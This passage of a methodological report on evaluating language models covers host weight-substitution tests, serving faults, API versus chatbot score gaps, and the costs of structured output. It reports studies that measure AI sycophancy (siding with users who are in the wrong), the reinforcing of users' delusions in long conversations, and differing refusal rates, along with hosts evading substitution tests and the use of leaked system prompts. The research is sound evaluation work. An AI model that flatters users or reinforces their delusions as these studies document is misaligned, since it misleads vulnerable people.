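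To check whether a host is serving the published weights, an evaluator needs a trusted copy for comparison. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected about ten completions per prompt from a host and from Meta's published Llama weights, then tested whether the two sets differed by more than chance. In the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 endpoints. In simulations, it detected altered models with a median probability of 77.4%. But a host can evade it by substituting a different model only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20% of outputs from an 8-bit model with 80% from the original, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag the original alone. Ordinary differences in serving software can also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a host is cheating.

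Changes are frequent enough to matter for an ordinary study. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* used the token probabilities that some APIs return to monitor 189 endpoints, and recorded 37 suspected changes, 34 of them affecting open-weight models. That is an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes happen independently at that rate, a month-long study of ten endpoints has about an even chance of including at least one. The hosts Lambda and Nebius replied to questions about suspected changes but declined to give details.

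### A serving fault at Anthropic

Quality can also fall when nobody has changed the model. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains how three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September of that year. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour (also reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to reach it again. Another bug affected the step that selects the most likely tokens, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

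Sticky routing is a particular problem for evaluators because it can cluster failures. If 16% of requests failed at random, every test run would lose a little accuracy, but with clustered failures one evaluator may see no problem while another gets mostly degraded answers. The usual confidence interval will then be too narrow because it assumes independent errors. The route also mattered, since the bugs affected Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI to different degrees.

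Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. During the investigation, Anthropic also added Claude Opus 3 to the incident's list of affected models on September 12. An evaluator should therefore check the provider's incident page again after a study ends.

### A procedure for the study

Before the study, testers should choose a dated version of the model wherever the provider offers one. For an open model, they should also record the host and the precision of the weights. If requests go through a router, testers should select one host and disable fallbacks, which would send requests elsewhere when that host is busy. They should then try one question that needs a very long answer, and one difficult question at each reasoning level. If the long answer stops early, the host may have applied a lower token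 limit. If the model uses about the same number of tokens at every level, the reasoning setting may not be reaching it.

During the study, keep the following for every call:

| Record | Problem it can help find |
|---|---|
| Model name sent and model name returned | A redirect to another version |
| Request identifier, host and time | A fault that the provider later traces to certain hours or servers |
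| Full request, including any earlier reasoning | A format or program that drops part of the conversation |
| Reason the output stopped, and token counts | A cut-off reply or an ignored reasoning setting |
| Error code and number of retries | Failed calls counted as wrong answers |

The returned name is only the provider's label, so a match doesn't prove which weights produced the answer. The provider's support staff can use the request identifier to find the call in their logs.

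Evaluators should count failed calls separately from wrong answers. If a model answers 150 of 198 questions correctly and 28 incorrectly, and 20 calls fail, its accuracy is 84.3% on completed calls and 75.8% on all questions. The lower figure describes what a user of that service received. The higher one may overstate the model's accuracy, because hard questions need longer answers and are more likely to time out or hit a token limit. For a claim about the model, evaluators should rerun the failed calls until they complete, raising the time or token limit if necessary, and report the original failure rate alongside the score.

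Testers should rerun a fixed set of control items throughout the study, mixed in with the main questions so that both take the same route. The items should resemble the study's own tasks, since other tasks may not reveal a decline. Anthropic tested a new length limit in Claude Code's system prompt for weeks in 2026 without seeing a decline, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop. Fifty items with four answers each give 200 answers per check. If those answers are independent, a check would detect a fall from 80% to 70% more than half the time, but it would usually miss a three-point fall. If the control score changes, testers should check the logs and the provider's incident page, then rerun the questions from the affected period under every condition, including those whose results looked normal.

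## Running the same test through the API and in the consumer product

Once an evaluator has fixed the model version and serving route as far as the provider allows, the most direct way to check whether an API result holds for a chatbot is to put the same questions to both. Wang and colleagues, who drew up the nine layers, did this on a large scale between March and May 2026 with seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes. Their procedure is worth copying, with a few corrections.

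### The procedure

Testing through a chat window is slow, so Wang and colleagues first made the test smaller. Six of their nine benchmarks cover general knowledge, arithmetic and common sense. These six contain 28,659 questions in total, and the researchers used a published selection of 858 of them. They added 200 questions from BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about social groups, and 200 expert-level factual questions from AA-Omniscience.

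The ninth benchmark, AITA, measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It has 100 pairs of posts. The first post in each pair comes from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the forum judged its author to be in the right. The second is a rewritten version in which the author is in the wrong. A model fails the pair if it sides with the author both times.

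This makes 1,458 prompts per run. With five runs, two routes and seven systems, the audit collected about 102,000 answers.

An operator logged in to each account by hand, then software selected the model, typed the prompt and waited until every other session, including the API programs, had the same question ready to submit. The software checked the page twice a second for two signs that the answer was complete, then saved the whole page. A separate program later removed menus, citation buttons and formatting, and scored the remaining text the same way as the API's answer.

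| Control | Confound it removes | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The same plain text on both routes | Different wording or file conversion | Hidden text that the product adds |
| New browser profile for each run, memory off | Earlier chats and saved preferences | Signals tied to the account |
| One plan and one network per provider, with runs spread over several accounts | A cheaper plan's weaker model, or one unusual account | Experiments that the provider doesn't announce |
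| Submission within seconds | A model update between the two tests | Different versions on the two routes at the same moment |
| Tools off, or a request not to search in every Gemini prompt | Facts or answer keys from the web | Gemini may search anyway |
| One scoring program for both routes | Formatting that confuses the scorer | A filter that changed the answer before display |
| Five runs per question | Luck in a single answer | A fault that lasts for a whole run |

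The audit is inconsistent about one control. According to its main text, every question went into a new chat, but according to an appendix, the main BBQ runs sent all 200 questions in one session, so the chat history included earlier questions when the model answered later ones. This history made little difference on BBQ. When Wang and colleagues also ran the test with a new chat for each question, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.1%, compared with 84.0% in the main runs, and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.7%, compared with 93.9%.

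### How far the scores differed

API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average across the nine benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. The interval is wide because the gap varied so much between benchmarks, and the statistical model treats the nine as a sample of the benchmarks someone might run. A second analysis kept the nine fixed and resampled only the questions, which gave a gap of 3.2 points and an interval from 2.8 to 3.6. This leaves little doubt that the API scored higher on these tests, but the wider interval is a better guide to the average gap over other tests of the same kind. The gap on any single new benchmark could fall outside both intervals. The sycophancy test raises the average, with a gap of 11.9 points compared with an average of about 2.4 for the other eight benchmarks.

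On WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which the model fills a blank with one of two options, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in ChatGPT. Guessing would give 50%. The gap seems to have varied between runs rather than being a steady effect of the product. The audit gives it a standard error of 4.9 points over five runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points between runs (4.9 × √5). With 133 questions, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most about 4 points. Some runs must therefore have gone much worse than others, which would happen if ChatGPT had switched to a weaker model during some of them. The test took place on March 8, three days after the date in the model's API name, and Epoch AI's work on hosts suggests that faults are especially likely this early. Evaluators should publish the score of each run, because an average doesn't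 show this variation.

The largest gap was Claude Haiku 4.5's on AITA, with 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the product. It sided with both authors in 27.4% of pairs through the API and 55.8% in the product. The runs agreed closely, with a standard error of 1.2 points, so a temporary fault is unlikely to explain the gap.

The product scored higher than the API in seven of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark. Only two of those differences are statistically significant, both for GPT 5.3 Instant. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, the model scored 91.3% in ChatGPT and 88.3% through the API. On BBQ, it scored 93.9% in ChatGPT and 91.5% through the API.

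The products were also less consistent. Wang and colleagues measured repeat agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong. Five runs make ten pairs, so if a model answers a question correctly in four of the five, six pairs agree and repeat agreement for that question is 60%. Repeat agreement averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the products, and it was higher through the API for all seven systems. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question twice would therefore get one right and one wrong answer about five times in 100, compared with about three in 100 through the API.

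Repeat agreement understates how much answers change, because it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. The sources behind an answer are much less stable. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, repeated requests shared 37.9% of their source domains through OpenAI's API and 26.0% in ChatGPT. For Gemini, they shared 43.0% through the API and 29.8% in the consumer product.

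The systems' rankings carried over only partly from the API to the product. Wang and colleagues correlated the seven systems' rankings on the two routes, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The mean correlation over nine benchmarks was 0.52. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, where they ran from about 92% to 96%. Part of the reordering on MMLU is probably noise. The audit used 96 MMLU questions, each worth about a point, so repeating the API test might swap several systems. Correlating two sets of API runs would give a useful baseline. Some reversals involved larger gaps, though. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku by 5.1 points through the API and trailed it by 0.7 in the product.

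The audit's abstract overstates the result when it says that moving from the API to the product can degrade performance as much as downgrading a full model version. GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 without reasoning differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark, close to the gap between API and product for GPT 5.4 Thinking. But that average ignores the direction of each difference, and the newer version scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks.

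### Trying to reproduce the product through the API

If the gap came from settings that developers can change, an evaluator could copy the product's settings and keep testing through the API. Wang and colleagues tried this with system prompts, sampling settings and reasoning effort.

For five of the systems, they found publicly circulated copies of the hidden system prompt and added them to the API requests. Repeat agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the products' 94.8%, so hidden instructions may explain most of the inconsistency. They didn't explain the accuracy gap. The audit says that the average absolute gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4. The scores in its appendix give different figures, 3.8 points without the copied prompt and 4.2 with it, but these don't show any narrowing either. Individual scores moved a good deal:

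| System and benchmark | API alone | API with copied prompt | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, AITA | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, AITA | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AITA | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3% | 63.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande | 94.0% | 92.6% | 75.0% |

The copied prompt nearly reproduced ChatGPT's score on one test, overshot Gemini's and moved Claude Opus 4.6's score away from its product's. On HellaSwag it lowered GPT 5.3 Instant's score by 25 points, although ChatGPT, which has its own hidden prompt, scored higher than the API alone. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date. A prompt written for a full product may also work differently in a bare API request, for example if it describes tools the request doesn't include. A system prompt can change a score a lot without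 making the API behave like the product.

Wang and colleagues varied temperature and top-p for four models on BBQ and HellaSwag, and accuracy didn't change significantly in any of the eight comparisons. The largest range was 1.6 points. This isn't surprising, because repeat agreement in these tests was about 98%. The models' answers varied on only a few questions, and extra randomness on those turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right.

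Raising the reasoning effort from low to high had a significant effect only for GPT 5.4 on HellaSwag, where the score rose from 92.1% to 94.4%. But this experiment left out WinoGrande and AITA, which had the largest gaps, and didn't include a run with reasoning off. Turning reasoning on matters more than raising the effort, since GPT 5.4 without reasoning scored only 82% to 87% on HellaSwag elsewhere in the appendices.

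It would therefore help to know which reasoning setting the main API tests used. The audit gives one for Gemini but none for GPT 5.4 or Claude. Judging by the scores in its appendices, GPT 5.4 may have run at high effort and Claude Haiku with reasoning off. GPT 5.4's main API scores were 94.6% on HellaSwag and 92.8% on BBQ, closest to its scores at high effort (94.4% and 92.5%). Claude Haiku's were 92.5% and 88.7%, much closer to its scores with reasoning off (about 92% and 88%) than with reasoning on (about 88% and 92%).

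If ChatGPT's Thinking mode was using less than high effort, that difference in settings explains part of GPT 5.4's gap. Reasoning effort can't explain the whole gap, because GPT 5.4 scored 85.4% on WinoGrande through the API with no reasoning, ten points above ChatGPT's 75.0%. Reasoning doesn't explain Haiku's results either, because turning it on in the API would bring the HellaSwag score close to the product's 89.2% but move the BBQ score further from the product's 84.0%.

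### Was it the same model?

The audit's most serious limit is still that each chatbot and its matching API name may not run the same weights. If ChatGPT had been serving a smaller version of GPT 5.4, the audit would have found the same kind of gap, and copying prompts or settings could not have closed it. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of citations in answers about mental health, and *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces*, a test of five chatbots on shingles, include similar warnings about their own results.

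Statistical tests that check for a substituted model don't solve this, because in a chat product the hidden system prompt could cause a mismatch as easily as different weights could.

Scores may also differ between accounts. When Wang and colleagues ran BBQ on three ChatGPT accounts with the same plan, the scores were 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. Chance could explain the low score (p = 0.08), but a three-point difference between accounts is about as large as the average gap between the API and the product.

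With search and memory off, however, the audit tested a reduced version of each chatbot, so its results are less representative of ordinary use. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of search in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*. They asked GPT-5.3 Instant 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, a safety benchmark, three times each, in ChatGPT and through the API, with search on and off. With search off, ChatGPT scored lower than the API on both benchmarks. Turning search on reduced accuracy by up to 8 points, and on one benchmark ChatGPT then scored higher than the API.

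With search off, Encarnación and colleagues' BBQ result also conflicts with the finding by Wang and colleagues that ChatGPT did better than the API on BBQ with the same named model. The two studies used different samples of questions, and Encarnación and colleagues used logged-out sessions, whereas Wang and colleagues used Enterprise accounts. Chance may also have contributed, since the difference between routes was significant only on SafetyBench. Relying on either study alone would make a reader too confident about which route is better on BBQ.

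### Refusals, long conversations and images

Multiple-choice questions can be scored with an answer key, but deciding whether a chatbot refuses or hedges more than its API requires a judge, and the result can depend on the choice of judge.

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements, on subjects such as religion, politics and sexuality, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the API and the website. They collected one answer per statement on each route. Two of the researchers, working together, and two language models judged which answer in each pair was more moderated, meaning more restricted or cautious. The table leaves out pairs the judges considered equal.

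| Judge | Gemini: website more moderated / API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated / API more moderated |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 9 | 18 / 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 / 6 | 78 / 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites consistently moderate more. All three judges' verdicts lean that way, but only Claude's are clearly beyond chance. If the website and the API moderated equally, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about 12% of the time, and 6 to 4 is close to an even split. A separate classifier, which assessed one answer at a time, labelled 86% of ChatGPT's website answers as moderated and 26% of its API answers. For Gemini, it labelled fewer answers as moderated on the website (78%) than through the API (89%).

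The judges also agreed poorly with one another. For the moderation verdicts, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.04 to 0.28, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When judging ChatGPT's answers, Claude and the researchers gave the same verdict for only 14% of the statements.

Two details of the design make the result harder to interpret. The prompts for the language models that judged the answers labelled each one as coming from the API or the website, which could have biased the models towards judging the website stricter. The tests also began with a sentence telling the chatbot that it was an expert at responding to statements, which was a system prompt in the API but part of the user's message on the website. A better study would hide the labels, put the sentence in the user's message in both cases and collect several answers to each statement.

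Long conversations add another difficulty, because each answer influences what the user says next. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns, starting from 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, apparent mania and similar subjects. They used another model, Kimi K2, to write the messages of a trusting user. Research assistants pasted these messages into ChatGPT by hand, while software sent them through the API. Two people graded every reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help, and gave each instance 1 to 3 points.

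GPT-4o averaged 12.70 points of harmful behaviour per turn through the API and 7.40 in ChatGPT, a gap of 5.3 points, which is well over twice its standard error of about 2. GPT-5 averaged slightly less through the API (1.95) than in ChatGPT (2.26), but that gap is well within the margin of error. GPT-5 also scored higher for helpfulness through the API (5.05 points against 3.22), though this difference could also be due to chance. Anyone who tested only through the API would have overestimated how much safer ChatGPT became when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, because harmful behaviour fell by 85% through the API but by 69% in the product.

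The gap for GPT-4o was largest early in the conversations and had closed by about turn 15, so a shorter or longer test would have given a different average. The two graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours, but the main results held with either grader's scores.

In the same study, OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest endpoint showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour on these openings in August 2025. In early October, the ratio was roughly reversed. OpenAI's October 3 update to ChatGPT may be the reason, since gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias for ChatGPT's current model. An evaluator who tested the API in August and the product in October could have mistaken this change for a difference between the API and the product.

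Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, showed chatbots images of eye charts made up of 61 letter Es and asked which way each E pointed. Claude had scored 98.6% through the API, but in the chat product it scored 71.7% in Fast mode and 73.8% in Thinking mode. Almost all of the difference came from one chart, on which every E pointed up. Claude read that chart perfectly through the API but got every letter wrong in Fast mode.

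Those percentages cover thousands of letters, but the letters on one chart aren't independent, since a model that misreads one upward E tends to misread all 61. The effective sample is therefore six charts. The API figures also came from an earlier test, and the researchers didn't always record the model version, so a model update could explain part of the difference.

The prompt mattered even more. The 98.6% came from a prompt that included a rule for working out the direction of an E. Without the rule, Claude scored 50.1% through the API but about 80% to 83% in the product. Adding the rule raised the API score by almost 50 points and lowered the product score by 8 or 9. Someone who tested both routes only with the rule would conclude that Claude read charts far better through the API, and someone who tested them only without it would conclude the opposite.

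### Why no single correction factor works

Subtracting 3.4 points from every API score does little to improve it as an estimate of the product's score. Across the audit's 63 combinations of system and benchmark, an uncorrected API score differs from the product's score by 3.7 points on average. The subtraction reduces the average error only to 3.4 points, and makes the estimate worse in 28 of the 63 cases. It would probably do worse on new data, because the correction was calculated from these same cases.

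A separate correction factor for each product would not last either, because a product's effect can reverse when its model changes. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT and the API three times each. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT asked the user for more information in 76% of answers and the API in 54%. With GPT-5.4, ChatGPT did so in 52% and the API in 77%. ChatGPT's answers were easier to read than the API's with the older model and harder to read with the newer one. The medical content differed much less. Only GPT-5.4 ran with reasoning and search, so the reversal may not come from the weights alone. Whatever the cause, a correction factor based on GPT-5.3 would have been wrong for GPT-5.4.

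Correcting an API score to estimate the product's score fails because the size and direction of the gap depend on the combination of model, task, prompt and settings. Statisticians call this an interaction. Measuring the gap for the product and task in question is more useful. Suppose an evaluator puts 200 questions to both routes. Only the API answers 15 of them correctly, only the product answers another 5 correctly, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest. The gap is (15 − 5) / 200, or 5 percentage points. Its standard error is √(15 + 5 − 10²/200) / 200, or about 2.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 9.3 points. The product probably does worse, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The estimate applies only to that product and those questions at the time of the test.

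### Practical limits

Testing a product takes much longer than testing an API. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries in three hours and paused for two hours whenever they reached a site's limit. At that pace, one queue can send 1,200 messages a day, and the 7,290 messages needed for one system take at least six days, long enough for the provider to update the model partway through.

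Automation can also fail or break the rules. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to control the websites with a browser program, but the sites blocked it, so they entered the prompts by hand. Encarnación and colleagues automated logged-out sessions and sent them through changing network addresses. This made a large sample possible, but a provider might treat traffic from different addresses differently. Wang and colleagues, who instead kept to one network, warn that terms of service may forbid browser automation even for research. An evaluator should read the terms first and consider asking for permission. An account ban halfway through would leave an incomplete sample, and moving to a new account would add another confound.

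Collecting answers by hand avoids some of these problems but limits the sample. The ChatGPT half of the delusion study took 560 turns of copying and pasting. Copying can also lose text. Pu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's copy button left out a short introduction that GPT-5.4 displayed before its final answer, so they selected the full text with the mouse. Results can also differ between operators. In the eye-chart study, two people who gave Claude's Thinking mode the same chart and prompt got the same main answer only 60% of the time. At least two people should therefore collect answers, and each should save the whole page or a screenshot.

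Some features have no equivalent in the API. ChatGPT has a health mode that can draw on a user's medical records. In Pu and colleagues' study, it didn't switch on for eight of the 50 questions, and those eight all concerned someone else's health. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require companies to offer researchers an API that reproduces the consumer product. That would make large tests practical, but researchers would still have to compare the API with the product. OpenAI already offered endpoints meant to match the models in ChatGPT, yet GPT-4o behaved very differently through the API and in ChatGPT.

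## Measuring the effect of structured output modes

In the comparisons between API and product, each model was free to word its answer, but many products don't allow this. The label-reading app, for example, has to return its four fields in a form the next program can read. This is usually JSON, a text format of named fields inside braces, such as {"strength": 500, "unit": "mg"}.

### Four ways to get JSON

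The simplest way to get structured output is to ask for JSON in the prompt. Nothing enforces the format, so the model may begin with a friendly sentence or wrap the JSON in a Markdown code fence, the marks that make text display as code.

JSON mode guarantees valid JSON. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* acknowledges that it doesn't guarantee particular fields. For example, an app that expects "strength" might receive "dose". According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a schema-enforcing mode differs from JSON mode in that it also guarantees field names and types. Neither guarantee holds if the reply hits the token limit before it is complete.

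With forced function calling, the model has to answer by filling in the arguments of a function, such as one that saves a label to a database. It can't decline to make the call, and it may write nothing except the arguments.

Studies of "structured output" have tested all four, and the results differ a great deal.

### How constrained decoding can remove the working

Schema enforcement usually relies on constrained decoding, in which the software blocks tokens that would break the schema and then rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one.

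Suppose a model starting its answer to a word problem gives a probability of 0.6 to "First", 0.3 to an opening brace and 0.1 to "The". The schema allows only the brace, so the software divides 0.3 by the total probability of the allowed tokens, also 0.3, which gives the brace a probability of 1. Without the schema, the model would start with "First" twice as often as with the brace.

Requiring structured output does little harm if the schema has a field for working. If the only field is a number called "answer", the model must go straight from the opening brace to the field name, a colon and the first digit. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a worker who earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times that for overtime, and who works 45 hours. In free text, a model can write that 40 × 10 is 400 and 5 × 12 is 60, then add the two. With the answer-only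 schema, it has to write the first digit of 460 before writing either product.

The loss in accuracy can be large. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave GPT-4o 100 competition problems from the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. The model scored 56% in free text, 17% when the prompt asked for JSON with only an answer, and 59% when the JSON also had a reasoning field. Fan requested these formats without enforcing them, so the drop to 17% came from omitting the reasoning, not from blocked tokens.

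*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that blocking tokens doesn't in itself make a correct answer less likely. Let Zᵢ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step i. The software divides each allowed token's probability by that step's Z, so a valid answer with probability P ends up with P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ). No Z is greater than one, so the result is never less than P.

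The proof requires that the schema allow the correct answer and that the reasoning before the answer be the same with and without enforcement. If the schema also restricts the reasoning, enforcement can help or hurt.

Evaluators can use the same argument as a check. If a model's reply at temperature 0 already fits the schema, enforcement should leave it unchanged, because the most likely token at every step was already allowed.

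### The dispute over format costs

Tam and colleagues started the dispute in 2024 by testing models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. They found that format restrictions reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that stricter formats generally reduced it more. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better.

Some of the reasoning losses came from the order of the output fields. In a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered first and explained afterwards. When Tam and colleagues later tried schema enforcement on GPT-4o-mini, it beat the looser JSON mode on all three reasoning tasks (91.7% against 87.0% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems). If strictness alone caused the losses, schema enforcement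 should have scored lower than JSON mode.

Kurt soon wrote a rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*. It was published by .txt, which makes constrained-decoding software and so has a commercial interest in the question. Nguyen and colleagues cite Kurt as arguing that the comparisons between constrained and unconstrained output were unfair.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, April 2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. It tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles in four formats, and ran the same format-requesting prompt with and without constrained decoding. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when constrained decoding also enforced it. The request therefore accounted for 4.2 of the 5.8 percentage points lost.

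These averages hide some larger effects of enforcement. On mathematics in JSON, Qwen3-8B lost 9.1 points from the request and another 6.5 from enforcement.

Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost nothing on average from the format request, and their scores often rose. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Four small or fast models are too few to show that the problem is solved for closed models in general. When the software enforced XML instead of JSON, however, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered JSON but not other formats.

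Fan's study followed in June 2026. Its most striking results are for GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, on the same kind of hard mathematics problems:

| How GPT-4o-mini answered | Accuracy | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode | 51% | 436 |
| Long schema in the prompt, not enforced | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

With 100 problems, the nine-point drop in JSON mode could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the drop to 10% could not. In the forced calls, the model wrote only the function's arguments and showed no working. When the call was optional, GPT-4o-mini called the function for only eight of the 100 problems and scored 57%.

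The long schema was 1,774 characters, so its 34% result might be due more to the prompt's complexity than to JSON. Fan checked this with a long prose prompt that asked for the same analysis without specifying a format. Over three runs, GPT-4o-mini averaged 62.3% with the short free-text prompt, 53.7% with the long prose prompt and 34.3% with the JSON prompt. About nine points of the loss therefore came from the extra instructions and about 19 from the format.

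Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity, so it lowers scores little when a task is easy for the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits this account, scoring 89.3% in free text and 88.7% in JSON. But when Fan later reran Sonnet on the longest schema, it scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original run. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the API because the other conditions stayed stable. That is plausible, but an API fault that affects only the longest schema is hard to distinguish from a real effect of the format. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, scored 96.2% on a mathematics competition without JSON and 91.0% with it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

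Nguyen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in October 2026. They tested ten open models with and without format enforcement, keeping the prompt and required format the same, and the models did at least as well with enforcement in every comparison. Part of the gain came from rules about the answer. For the last-letter task with four names, they allowed only four-letter answers, which raised Llama 3 8B's score from 53.6% to 71.0% when it reasoned in free text first. Enforcing the format without that rule added nothing. An evaluator who uses such a rule should count it as extra help, because it restricts the model to answers of the correct length.

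Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found the opposite. On 200 GSM8K problems, requesting JSON changed accuracy only modestly and raised it for two of three models. Enforcing JSON then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Why the results seemed to conflict

Many early comparisons changed the prompt, the order of the fields and the decoder together. A test that compares "think step by step" in free text with "return an answer in JSON" mostly measures the effect of leaving out the reasoning steps, even if the chart labels the gap "constrained decoding". Once Lee and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues held the prompt fixed, their findings agreed more than their titles suggest. Both found that JSON can be worse than free reasoning, and both attribute most of that gap to the prompt. In the October study, Llama 3 8B scored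 2.0% on the last-letter task with enforced JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned freely first. A study can therefore find that enforcement improves JSON results but that JSON is still a poor choice.

Differences in scoring explain much of the remaining disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues marked a reply wrong if it put correct JSON inside a code fence or after some free text. Lee and colleagues looked for the answer elsewhere in the reply when the JSON didn't parse.

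The strict rule makes enforcement look much better. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% when only asked for JSON and 86.7% with enforcement, but the parser accepted only 0.2% of the unenforced replies. For Llama 3 8B, enforcement raised the score from 42.1% to 71.8%, but the parser accepted only 58.7% of the unenforced replies, and about 72% of those were correct (42.1 / 58.7). Enforcement made more replies readable, with little sign that it improved the arithmetic.

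A made-up example shows how both sides can be right. Out of 200 replies to a request for JSON, 160 contain the correct answer, but the app can't parse 30 of those. With enforcement, the app can parse all 200 replies, and 150 are correct. Enforcement therefore raises accuracy from 65% to 75% under strict scoring, which counts replies the app can't parse as wrong, but lowers it from 80% to 75% under lenient scoring, which counts any reply containing the correct answer. A developer can use the strict comparison to see what the app will receive and the lenient one to see what happened to the model's answers.

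Lenient scoring might also explain Verma's result for Llama 3.1. If the model wrote out its reasoning before the JSON when the format wasn't enforced, and the scorer still found the answer, then enforcing the format would have removed that reasoning. The raw replies would show whether this happened, so they are worth saving.

Token limits caused other false alarms. In Fan's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% in free text to 52.5% with the long JSON schema, whereas Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model. Fan had capped replies at 2,048 tokens, and 49% of the JSON replies hit the cap. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0%. In Verma's first run, the free-text replies were cut off instead. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-8B ran out of tokens before answering and scored 27.2% on a benchmark where it usually gets about 92%.

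### Valid structure and wrong values

A reply can satisfy every rule in a schema and still be wrong. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues at Apple, 2026) pairs about 1,800 images, such as menus, charts and app screens, with schemas for a model to fill in. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, produced a valid structure for 97.7% of the images, but it got 73.1% of the fields right and filled in the whole record correctly for 18.9% of the images.

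Small error rates compound across a record. If a model gets each of ten fields right 85% of the time, independently, only about 20% of records (0.85¹⁰) are entirely right. The 18.9% also understates what the model can do, because the scoring allows small differences in spelling and numbers but can reject a correct description that is worded differently. However, the scoring is too generous about extra fields, which it doesn't penalise. A label reader could invent an expiry date for a box that has none without lowering its score.

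Feng and colleagues compared the providers' structured output modes with plain requests for JSON on about 1,200 of the images. All six models got fewer fields right in the structured mode, by 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the share of valid replies rose from 92.4% to 99.7%, but the share of correct fields fell from 63.0% to 60.5%. The GPT-5 and Gemini models also produced fewer valid replies in the structured mode. That shouldn't happen if the format is truly enforced, unless replies fail or end early. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps may differ in size for current ones.

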